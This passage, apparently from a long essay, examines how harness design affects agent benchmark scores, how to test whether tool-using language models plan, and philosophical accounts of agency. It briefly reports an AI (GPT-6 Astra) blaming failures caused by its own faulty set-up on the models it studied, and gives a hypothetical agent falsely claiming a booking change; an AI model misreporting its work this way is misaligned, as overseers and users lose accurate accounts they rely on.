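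It isn't clear that better models will make the harness matter less. The gains from renaming tools were smaller on average in larger models, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't need Wang's verification feature. But StateM's gain was slightly larger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and bash helped two strong models a great deal.

### Moving decisions out of the model

Developers use this dependence by looking for decisions that ordinary code can make more reliably than the model and moving them into the harness.

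The simplest method is for the developer to decide in advance which tools could be relevant and offer only those. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting the tools from 15 to 2 raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100%. A short list can't help if the right tool isn't on it. A decoder that allows only the listed names can also make a small model less likely to decline to call a tool.

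When an application needs hundreds of tools, the harness can keep most of their schemas out of the prompt until the model looks for them. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a documentation page, describes the process:

1. The model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few common tools.
2. When it needs something else, it writes a query, such as "weather".
3. Software compares the query with the names and descriptions of all the tools and returns the three to five best matches.
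4. The harness adds the full schemas of those tools to the conversation, and the model calls one of them.

Software now narrows the list of tools, while the model still writes the search query and chooses from the results. Anthropic says that the schemas for a typical set of five services take up about 55,000 tokens, and that search reduces this by more than 85%. It also says that Claude gets noticeably worse at choosing the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 of them. In Wang's tests, with catalogues of 10 to 1,000 tools, a similar search reduced token use by about 4,000 on average, and the models found the right tool at least as often as with the full list.

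Code can also fill in arguments. If the customer has already picked an order from a menu, OpenAI advises developers to offer a `submit_refund()` tool with no arguments and let the application supply the order number. The model still decides whether to request the refund, but it can't mistype the order number. This helps most when a call has many arguments. In the earlier example of a call with ten arguments, code that supplied six of them would raise the chance of a fully correct call from 35% to 66%.

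OpenAI recommends combining two tools if one is always called after the other. For example, a tool that looks up a location could also mark it on the map. The software then handles the second step, so the model can't omit it or do it at the wrong time.

Programmatic tool calling goes further, since the model writes a program that makes many calls. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains that the program can filter the results before they reach the model. The Chinese version of the page, *编程式工具调用*, gives the example of checking whether 20 employees kept to their budgets. With ordinary calls, the model would make 20 requests and read thousands of expense items. With programmatic calling, one script makes all 20 queries and returns only the employees who overspent. The model still designs the procedure, but the script controls what to call next and what to discard at each step, so the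 model may never see an expense report that has an unexpected format.

The benefit varies by task. Anthropic reports an average improvement of 11% on web research tests, with 24% fewer input tokens. Mak and colleagues also found large token savings compared with calling typed tools one at a time, but the score clearly improved in only one of four cases, from 44.9% to 52.9% for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany. In the other three, it stayed about the same or fell slightly.

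### What a fair claim needs

If a company's agent completes 80% of a set of test cases for refund requests, the result is evidence about the model and the software around it together. The company needs several comparisons to say how much the model contributed.

A study could measure the software's contribution by running the model with and without its tools. This works well for arithmetic or general knowledge questions, which a model might answer alone, as in the test of Toolformer with its tool calls disabled. The comparison isn't useful for tasks like issuing refunds, because an agent without tools can't change the database and will always fail.

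Running other models in the same harness is more informative. If a much smaller model completes 78% of the cases, the company's choice of model hardly matters for this work. But a harness tuned for one model may put the others at a disadvantage, as StateM's original runbook did with DeepSeek.

The company should therefore also test its model in several harnesses, on cases that weren't used to tune them, and report the range of scores. It needs enough cases to tell a real difference from luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that GPT-4o's score on τ-bench ranged from 40% to 67% across four harnesses. But the test had only 15 tasks, so the gap was four tasks, and chance alone could shift a score by about two.

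A simple script takes the least effort of any comparison and is the easiest to forget. It might look up the customer's latest order and refund it if the purchase was less than 30 days ago, without using a language model. If the script completes 60% of the cases, most of the 80% is weak evidence of the model's ability, because fixed rules were enough for those cases. An agent can pass many of τ-bench's airline tasks even by doing nothing. Wang ran a scripted controller through the interface experiments before testing any language model, which showed the effects of the interface without a model making decisions.

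## Does a sequence of tool calls show planning?

Planning, the fifth rung of the ladder, means choosing what to do now by representing and comparing the outcomes of possible later actions. A list of calls may look the same whether or not the agent planned, because planning concerns how the agent picked them.

An agent can produce a good sequence of tool calls without planning. It may react, picking whichever call looks best after each new result. It may repeat a routine that worked on similar tasks in training. Or the harness may set the order, for example when a runbook requires the agent to test its work before it can finish.

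### A flight and a ferry

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to get her to an island on Friday for at most €200. She has to fly to a port and take a ferry from there, and all tickets are non-refundable. The agent's tools search for flights and ferries and book them. These are the options:

| Option | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Morning flight | arrives 11:00 | €120 |
| Evening flight | arrives 20:00 | €60 |
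| Only ferry | leaves 17:00 | €50 |

The evening flight is cheaper, but it arrives three hours after the ferry has left. Once the agent has booked it, the remaining €140 won't cover the morning flight and the ferry, which together cost €170, so the trip is impossible. The right sequence is to search for flights, search for ferries, book the morning flight and then book the ferry.

A planning agent works out whether each flight would get the traveller to the ferry in time and rejects the evening one. A reacting agent that goes by price books the evening flight and discovers the problem when it tries to book the ferry. But a reacting agent that takes the first search result books the morning flight if it is listed first. An agent with the routine "take the earliest arrival" also books the morning flight, without comparing anything. The harness might even remove flights that miss the ferry before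 the model sees the results, in which case the developer's code made the comparison.

All of these can leave the same record. To tell them apart, we have to change the task. For example, if the ferry now leaves at 22:00 and costs €90, the morning flight and the ferry would cost €210, which is over the limit, so the evening flight is the only right choice.

| How the agent chooses a flight | Ferry at 17:00 for €50 | Ferry at 22:00 for €90 |
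|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | fails | succeeds |
| Earliest arrival | succeeds | fails |
| Compares whole trips | succeeds | succeeds |

A fixed rule could look like planning if the agent were tested on only one timetable. An agent that succeeds on both might still rely on harness code that compares whole trips for the model, so it also has to be tested on both timetables without that code.

### The harmless trap

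Animal researchers have long had this problem. In the trap-tube test, food lies in a transparent tube with a hole in the floor, and the animal has to push the food out with a stick. If it pushes from the wrong end, the food falls into the hole. In 1994, the primatologists Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli reported that one of four capuchin monkeys had learned to push from the correct end reliably. When they turned the tube upside down, so that the hole was above the food and couldn't catch it, she still avoided the hole. She had probably learned which end to use without learning that food falls into holes.

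That conclusion is uncertain, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. One that understood the tube might still avoid the trap out of habit. In 2005, the psychologist Francisco Silva and colleagues found that adult humans often avoid the harmless trap too. A better test penalizes the old behaviour. The 22:00 ferry does this, because an agent that still takes the early flight can no longer afford the crossing.

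Developers can build similar tests by changing what a tool does and updating its description, since an agent can't plan around a change it can't know about. Suppose `book_flight` used to make a final purchase but now holds a seat for a day at no charge. An agent following a routine will carry on as before, while an agent that plans can hold both flights and then look at the ferries.

Removing a tool can be just as informative about whether an agent plans. If a developer removes `cancel_booking` from the tool list of an agent that usually corrects mistakes with it, the agent should become more careful before its first booking if it plans ahead. An agent that only reacts will behave as usual until it needs to cancel something.

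In the opposite test, a disguise, the researcher replaces words such as "flight" and "ferry" with random strings but keeps the rules, so the right choice stays the same. A routine that depends on familiar words should fail, but even a system that plans will probably do somewhat worse, as with renamed tools.

### From PlanBench to the planning competition

Researchers have tested planning in language models mostly with formal puzzles. One is Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. It is part of PlanBench, a benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues. In 2023, this group reported that GPT-4 found a working plan for only about 12% of problems on average, and did worse when they disguised the names. They argued that language models can't plan and only retrieve something resembling plans they have seen.

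Results were similar a year later. In *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, passed only 15.6% of the tasks in TravelPlanner, which asks for itineraries that respect a budget and other requirements. They also deleted the rules of Blocksworld from the prompt to see whether models had been using them. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

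| Model | Rules in the prompt | Rules deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 48.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 45.4 | 45.4 |

After the researchers fine-tuned the two smaller models on 100 solved problems, the models hardly needed the rules. They may have learned a routine, or they may have learned Blocksworld's rules, which never change, and kept planning with them. Changing a rule would have better distinguished these possibilities. For example, if the table had room for only three blocks, a model that always began by spreading the blocks out would have made illegal moves.

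Xie and colleagues also measured how much each step of a plan depended on the goal by blanking out the goal and recording how far the step's probability fell. It fell less for later steps, which they took as a sign that models make less use of the goal as a plan goes on. But later steps also depend on earlier ones, which may already contain the same information as the goal. Longer plans also failed more often, which is stronger evidence for their interpretation.

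*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, and concluded that the models still needed such programs for consistent results. This conclusion is now out of date for the best models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight puzzle domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These tasks are much harder than those in PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, compared with up to 477 in the new ones.

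Each model received the rules and the task in a formal notation, two worked examples from other domains, and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools and had to write out the whole plan, which a program checked step by step. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. In a second round, random strings replaced every name. The table gives the number of tasks solved, out of 360.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
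|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the competition's winners on the ordinary tasks and nearly matched the best of them on the disguised ones. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. The conventional planners still need far less computation, often finishing within seconds on a single processor core.

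In this set-up, the model has to submit its whole plan before any step is carried out, so it can't be reacting to results, and no harness chose the steps. The model could still be following a learned routine rather than planning.

### Could a rule of thumb do it?

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the disguised tasks. In four domains it regularly recognised the puzzle from its structure alone, and in the other four it never did. With the disguise, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success had depended on recognising puzzles, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it never recognised.

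Some of the puzzles also have simple solutions. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor to tighten some nuts and has to collect single-use spanners on the way. Walking past a spanner is short-sighted, since the worker can't go back for it, but picking up every spanner solves every such task. Gemini solved all 45.

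A model must still learn or work out such a rule. Gemini solved 44 of the Spanner tasks when the names in them were random, and it never identified the puzzle in its reasoning. To work out the rule from the task description, it had to see that it couldn't go back and that it would need the objects later. This requires comparing what different actions would lead to, even if one comparison is enough for the whole plan. Gemini might have recognised Spanner without saying so, but the simpler explanation is that it reasoned from the rules of the task.

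Sokoban is a harder test because no simple rule solves it. A worker pushes boxes around a warehouse but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Gemini solved 15 of 45 tasks with ordinary names and 14 with random ones, while the three conventional planners solved 17 to 22. Gemini recognised the puzzle despite the random names, but recognising Sokoban isn't enough to solve a new warehouse.

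Corrêa and colleagues define planning as finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. There is little room for dispute that the best models can plan by that definition. The stricter definition used here also depends on how the system found the sequence, and the disguised tasks are good evidence on that too. This evidence doesn't show that a model plans whenever it has tools, since an agent that could plan a trip may still book the first flight it finds.

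### Choosing experiments

A model doing research has no complete list of rules to work from. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments when another model carries them out. The tested model, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The eight tasks come from AI development, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so a pointless experiment leaves less time for better ones.

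The main measure is called the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needs / processor hours the model needs

for the same score. If an expert takes 20 hours to reach a score and a model takes 10, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

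This shows good choices under a limited budget, which isn't quite the same as planning, because the Researcher sees a score after every experiment and could do well by reacting sensibly to each one. Older models followed something close to a routine. OpenAI's o1, for example, typically found one workable solution and spent the rest of its time adjusting the settings. Newer models keep improving their solutions for longer. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs found a better solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

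Planning requires some idea of what an experiment will show before it runs. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models have this by giving them 1,173 descriptions of experiments, along with the earlier results from the same run, and asking them to predict each score. They divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next in that run. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. The best models have an average error of around 0.41, about halfway between the two.

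So models can partly predict an experiment's results, but it is less clear whether they use those predictions to choose experiments. In one variant, the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. It then commonly wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency was 1.38 times as high as before, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

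None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component, meaning one without precedent in the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' solutions. The lack of invention is weak evidence against planning, because most people who plan well, for a journey or an experiment, combine things that already exist.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

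In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and that the proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody had completed a Lean proof of this theorem before, so the agents had none to copy.

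The agents did have a route to follow, the argument that Andrew Wiles published in 1995, as simplified in a later exposition. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the work, also occasionally set priorities, such as tackling an object called the Jacobian early. Much of the organisation came from the harness, a platform called Prove2Me. It kept a graph of which theorems depended on which, and agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. Earlier attempts without the platform had failed because the agents lost track of the project. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University research lab where Peng's group built the platform.

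The agents still had to make choices that neither the textbook nor the graph made for them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from their reasoning. On the third day, an agent dropped a planned route after another agent showed that it rested on a false claim. On the fourth day, an agent was checking a colleague's estimate that one lemma would take a few days. It worked out that the proof would require a theorem by Ribet, which the project had estimated would take months. It then found an easier route that covered the curve needed for Fermat's theorem, but not the lemma as stated. This agent reasoned backwards from a goal to what it would require, and compared how much work two routes would take.

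These excerpts are suggestive, but Claude chose most of them, so they aren't a fair sample. The agents' forecasts could also be far off. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

Mistakes are also easier to recover from in formal proof than on the ferry trip. Lean reports an error as soon as it checks a faulty step, and an agent whose lemma fails loses time but can try again. Many agents can therefore make a lot of progress by trying things and reacting to the results, with less foresight than a task with irreversible steps would require.

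Anthropic later repeated the project with less support. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent led, the others helped, and they tracked their tasks in an ordinary shared database. They finished in 28.7 hours. This is good evidence that the agents could divide and schedule the work without a graph made for the purpose. But they started with 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first run, so they didn't have to find the main stages themselves.

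### Stopping at the first attempt

Results from ordinary office and research work are less impressive. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do, and grades the output as it would an employee's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met that standard. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

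*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It didn't foresee this, and later reported the failures as a key finding about the models instead of a fault in its own set-up.

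Models also did poorly on Epoch AI's test of invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that had to discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time.

Feedback probably explains part of why models keep improving their solutions in TasteVal but settle for a first attempt at Epoch AI. TasteVal's Researcher gets a score after each experiment, and Lean checked the Fermat agents' proofs, whereas a research plan or a chart comes with no score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the fall wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that some of what looks like foresight is a good response to clear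 feedback.

However, an agent that relies on its first attempt may still have planned, since it could have compared several courses of action before choosing one. An agent can also revise its work twenty times without planning, by reacting to each complaint. Epoch AI's results are stronger evidence that the models plan poorly and don't habitually check their plans than that they don't plan at all.

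### Looking ahead inside the model

Behaviour can only show that a choice fitted its later consequences. To find out whether a model represents those consequences beforehand, researchers have to look inside it. The clearest example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit".

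The researchers found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active before the model wrote the first word of the second line, although it produces one token at a time and could have looked for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The intended last word therefore affected which words came before it.

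This nearly fits the definition of planning. The model represented a later step, had more than one candidate for it, and chose its earlier steps to fit it. The result shows that writing one token at a time doesn't prevent a model from looking ahead. But the plan covered only a single line of verse, and the experiment involved no tools and no results from outside the model.

The internal evidence on tool calls is more limited, because the tool-call vector and the tool vectors described earlier concern the call that the model is about to make. Evidence of planning would have to concern a later call. In the ferry example, a researcher could train a classifier on the hidden state just before the agent books a flight, and test whether it predicts which ferry the agent will book two calls later.

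To provide evidence of planning, the classifier would have to predict later calls better than a program given only the request and the calls so far, because a fixed routine can also make later calls predictable. If an agent always follows an order lookup with a refund, for example, the refund is predictable from the first call. The researcher would then have to change the model's internal representation of the ferry, as Anthropic's researchers did with the rhyme, and check whether the agent picks a different flight. If replacing the 17:00 ferry with a 22:00 one switched its choice to the evening flight, the later step would be influencing the earlier one.

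### Why a written plan isn't enough

Many agents write a plan before they act, but this doesn't make such experiments unnecessary. A model can write a plan because its training examples began with one, and then choose each call from the latest result. It can also make a decision first and write the reasons afterward, as in the steering experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues. A model can even plan without writing the plan down, as when it settled on a rhyme for the couplet.

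Sometimes the text does matter, because a model can use written reasoning as people use pencil and paper. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on disguised puzzles than on ordinary ones, occasionally reaching the 65,536-token limit. It may have been working out in writing what the familiar names would otherwise have suggested. In the Fermat project, agents read a shared plan that others had written, so the text could direct their work even if no single agent had the whole plan in its hidden state.

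Editing an agent's written plan directly tests whether the plan influences its actions. Suppose an agent has written that it will book the morning flight because the ferry leaves at 17:00. The harness changes "morning" to "evening", leaves the search results unchanged and lets the agent continue. If the agent still books the morning flight, something other than the written plan determined the choice. If it books the evening flight, the written plan does drive its actions, but the agent isn't checking whether following the plan would make the traveller miss the ferry.

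### What should count as evidence?

An observation supports planning only if it is more likely under planning than under the rival explanations. Suppose a planning agent gets the ferry trip right 90% of the time with either timetable, and its attempts are independent. An agent that follows the rule "take the earliest arrival" gets the trip right every time with the original timetable, so success with that timetable slightly favors the rule over planning, however sensible the calls look.

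The planning agent succeeds with both timetables 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), an agent that picks a flight at random does so 25% of the time, and an agent that follows either fixed rule never does. If an agent gets five such pairs right, with new places and prices each time, that result is about 350 times as likely for a planning agent as for one that guesses (0.81⁵ / 0.25⁵ ≈ 357).

The pairs have to be unfamiliar, or the agent may have learned the answer to each. The short-sighted choice has to look attractive and do lasting damage, or an agent could recover by reacting to problems as they arise. τ-bench's shop offers such a choice because an order can be changed only once, so an agent that changes the first item before asking about the others can't change the rest. But if the shop's policy tells the agent to collect all the changes first, it can avoid this mistake by following instructions,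 without planning ahead.

Other signs are weaker evidence. A long sequence of calls may reflect a long routine or a good harness. A planner would look things up before acting, but training can also instil this as a habit. Agents that vary the order of their lookups between attempts, as those in the Princeton study did, may still be planning, since the order often doesn't matter.

The disguised planning puzzles come closest to meeting these conditions, and the best models do well on them. This is good evidence that such models can plan when the rules are explicit and they have room to reason. To test for planning in an agent that books trips or issues refunds, a developer would have to change something late in the task, such as the time of the last ferry, and see whether the agent's first action changes.

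## Does tool use show agency?

An agent that cancels a customer's flight and books a later one does three things that people associate with acting. It changes the world by freeing one seat and filling another. It chooses means to an end, such as looking up the booking number it needs for the cancellation. And when the airline's system rejects a date, the agent sends a corrected one. Nobody would doubt that a human clerk who did all this was acting. According to the argument from tool use, the AI system is therefore acting too, and so has agency, the sixth rung of the ladder.

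Simpler devices do some of these things. An electric door changes the world, a route-finding program selects means to an end, and a thermostat corrects the temperature when it drifts. Defenders of the argument can reply that none of these devices does all three across thousands of tasks described in ordinary language. The system is closer to the clerk in this respect, but philosophers disagree about what makes the clerk an agent.

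### Does the system correct itself?

The first premise is clearly true of a system that can issue refunds, and results on the disguised planning puzzles support the second for the best models. The third is less certain.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that had just made a failed tool call. It compared the probability of that exact call before and after the call and its error message entered the transcript. The probability rose in all six models, by an average of 17.38 nats (a logarithmic unit), which makes the call about 35 million times as likely. The increase is so large partly because any exact string of text is very unlikely before a model has seen it. But even when the only options were four fixed actions, the failed call's probability rose from near zero to a large share of the total. Most of the effect came from copying, since models tend to repeat text that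 is already in the transcript. The error message raised the probability slightly further, perhaps because it repeated the tool's name and the faulty argument.

Stronger models recover far more often, as Claude Opus 5 did in ThinkingBox, but recovery depends on how the failure appears. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) finds that, across 1,920 trials, agents detected a fault mainly when the tool returned an explicit error. Reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts and recovered no more often. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents that benefited from accurate tools could do worse with persistently misleading tools than with no feedback.

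A changed call isn't necessarily a correction, either. *SciAgentGym* (2026) defines a measure called adaptation:

adaptation = P(next action differs from the last one | the last one failed)

A program that picked a random new action after every failure would score close to 1. A second measure, switching, is the fraction of moves to a different tool or strategy that succeed. If an agent switches tools after 30 failures and 12 of the new calls work, its switching score is 0.4. The third premise requires this kind of success, which the best models often achieve when the error is visible.

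### Acting for a reason

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe characterised intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. The clerk can answer that she cancelled the booking because the customer wanted a later flight. If she had hit the key with her elbow, she would reject the question because she had no reason for doing it.

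A language model can also answer "Why?", but its answer may have nothing to do with what caused the call. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered a model into setting the volume to 100, it explained that the user must have wanted this. Donald Davidson's 1963 account of acting for a reason excludes such cases. In his account, a reason consists of wanting something and believing that the action will help bring it about, and a person acts for that reason only if it causes the action. Davidson later added that the reason has to cause the action in the right way. For example, a climber might want to be rid of the man on his rope, and be so unnerved by this desire that he lets go. His desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally.

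On Davidson's account, a tool-calling model acts only if something like a belief and something like a desire cause its calls. There is some evidence that models have something like beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model that moved through a grid towards a goal. They could recover a rough map of its position and the goal's from its internal states, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. Evidence of something like a desire is harder to find. Adding the tool-call vector makes a model start a call, but being pushed to make a call is not the same as wanting something that the call would satisfy. Cheng and colleagues even found that the internal direction for needing a tool and the one for calling it were nearly unrelated.

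Another of Anscombe's examples suggests what to look for. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, he corrects the record, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper has made a mistake in what he did and has to change what is in the basket. An agent that tells a hotel guest "I've added your request" when the booking is unchanged has produced a false record. If it treated the request as a goal, it would check the booking, find the request missing and add it.

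Some philosophers think no such behaviour would be enough. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a responsible agent needs intentionality of its own, meaning that its states are about things in their own right. A word on a map is about a town only because people use it that way, and Keshet thinks a model's outputs get their meaning in the same way. He adds that probabilistic mappings from input to output fully describe the model, and that drawing a token at random isn't choosing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It accepts that a model's words might refer to things, but says this wouldn't show that the model refers to them intentionally.

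Keshet is right about random draws, but software can also pick the most likely token every time and the model will still call tools, so randomness doesn't settle the question. His appeal to input-output mappings is weaker. Millière and Buckner (2024) call this kind of argument the "Re-description Fallacy" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. A complete mathematical description of a model doesn't reveal which internal mechanisms produce its behaviour, just as a complete physical description of a person's brain wouldn't by itself settle whether that person has reasons. Researchers have to intervene on the mechanisms to find out which ones produce the behaviour. The claim about borrowed meaning doesn't depend on the input-output argument, and intervention experiments can't easily test it.

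### Is useful prediction enough?

Daniel Dennett's account requires much less. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. We can use physics, or the system's design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Or we can assume that the system has beliefs and goals and will do what makes sense given them. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's move from its circuits, but a good player can often predict it by asking what would help the program win. Dennett held that if this third strategy works reliably, the system really does have beliefs and goals, and we needn't look for anything further inside it.

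People can predict what many tool-calling systems will do, at least some of the time, by assuming that the systems have goals. Someone who assumes that a booking agent wants the customer on the later flight can predict that it will look up the reservation, search for seats and retry after an error, without knowing anything about tokens. This strategy also fails in ways that it wouldn't with a human clerk. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, stopped answering many easy questions once its prompt contained a related tool. Knowing how the model responds to tool descriptions is more useful for predicting that behavior than assuming that it has a goal.

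The forum post *tools agents and sycophantic things* treats "tool" and "agent" as patterns that help us predict behaviour. On this view, the same model can fit one pattern in one conversation and the other in the next, so we needn't choose between them permanently. This is consistent with Dennett, but it doesn't settle whether the system has goals when nobody is trying to predict it.

### Bacteria and chatbots

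A bacterium swims towards sugar because it needs sugar to keep itself alive. For Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, this makes it a clear case of an agent, and ChatGPT isn't one. They apply three conditions from an account that Barandiaran and others published in 2009:

- Individuality. The system produces or sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium builds its own membrane, whereas people build and maintain the language model.
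- Normativity. Things can go well or badly for the system by standards that arise from its own existence. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad. The model's standards come from a training objective that somebody else chose, and it loses nothing when it fails.
- Interactional asymmetry. The system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings. A patient whom a nurse turns over in bed benefits from the movement but doesn't perform it.

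Tools help a model meet only the last of these conditions, asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros describe tools as giving a model a kind of body, and they accept that a model running in a loop, where each output shapes the next input, partly meets this condition. But no number of tools would give the model a life to maintain. They call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks.

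Barandiaran and Almendros support their argument by claiming that such a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it. That claim is now outdated, since current agents often change their approach after a tool result without further input from the user. This doesn't undermine their main argument, because a system can be excellent at noticing errors and still have nothing at stake. The main dispute is whether agency requires a stake. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves say that on the older view of the mind as information processing, it is hard to deny that these systems are agents.

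### What the training was for

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. On this account, an agent has learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. An image classifier also learns, but its answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to use one output to prepare for another.

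Butlin illustrates the difference with Q-learning, a method that has taught programs to play Atari games. The program estimates Q, the total reward that it can expect after taking an action in a given state. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

error = R + γ × Q(next) − Q(now)

R is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount for later rewards. Suppose a booking system learned this way. Looking up a reservation earns no immediate reward, so R is 0. If the best next call has an expected reward of 0.8, γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for the lookup is 0.3, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.42. The system then raises its estimate for the lookup because of the reward it expects from the next call.

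Developers rarely train language models with Q-learning, but Butlin also accepts cruder methods that record only how much reward eventually followed an action. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks, as in Search-R1 and ReTool, seems to qualify, because the models' calls changed what they read next and the reward depended on the final answer. Toolformer does not qualify, because it learned to predict text, and neither do models that only imitate example calls. Although ToolRL used reinforcement learning, it does not qualify either, because it rewarded each call for matching a reference, regardless of what the call would have led to.

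On this account, therefore, the calls alone can't show whether a system is an agent. If a developer trained a second model to copy Search-R1's transcripts until both made the same searches, only the original would be an agent. Butlin accepts such results and compares goals to biological functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping is why hearts survived selection, and similarly a trained system has a goal because of what its training preserved. If Butlin is right, a company's training records are better evidence of agency than any number of successful tool calls. Critics may find it odd that two systems with the same abilities and the same future behaviour could differ in agency.

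Butlin's account also separates agency from planning. On this account, a program that plans with a model of the world supplied by its programmer is not an agent, because it hasn't learned. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view and defines agency as the ability to model what one's possible actions would lead to. On that definition, evidence of planning is most of the evidence needed to show agency. The language models that acted as researchers in TasteVal's experiments could partly predict the results of experiments before running them, so they would have some of this ability.

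### Swapping two tools

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent, roughly, if it would change its way of acting if its actions had different effects. The system doesn't have to be alive, and the test doesn't depend on how it describes itself. A rock blocking a pipe keeps the water in, but it isn't an agent by this test because it wouldn't change its shape if the pipe were wider.

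Their main example is a mouse on ice. It stands between two squares and can step left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up where it stepped, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If it steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it steps left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times in four. The two figures change places, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will step left in order to end up on the right.

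The same test works for tools. Suppose an agent controls the temperature of a greenhouse with two tools, `heat` and `cool`. Each changes the temperature by one degree and returns the new reading. The greenhouse is at 16°C and the user wants 20°C. Somebody has swapped their wiring, so `heat` now cools and `cool` heats, but the tools' names and descriptions haven't changed. The agent calls `heat`, and the tool returns 15°C.

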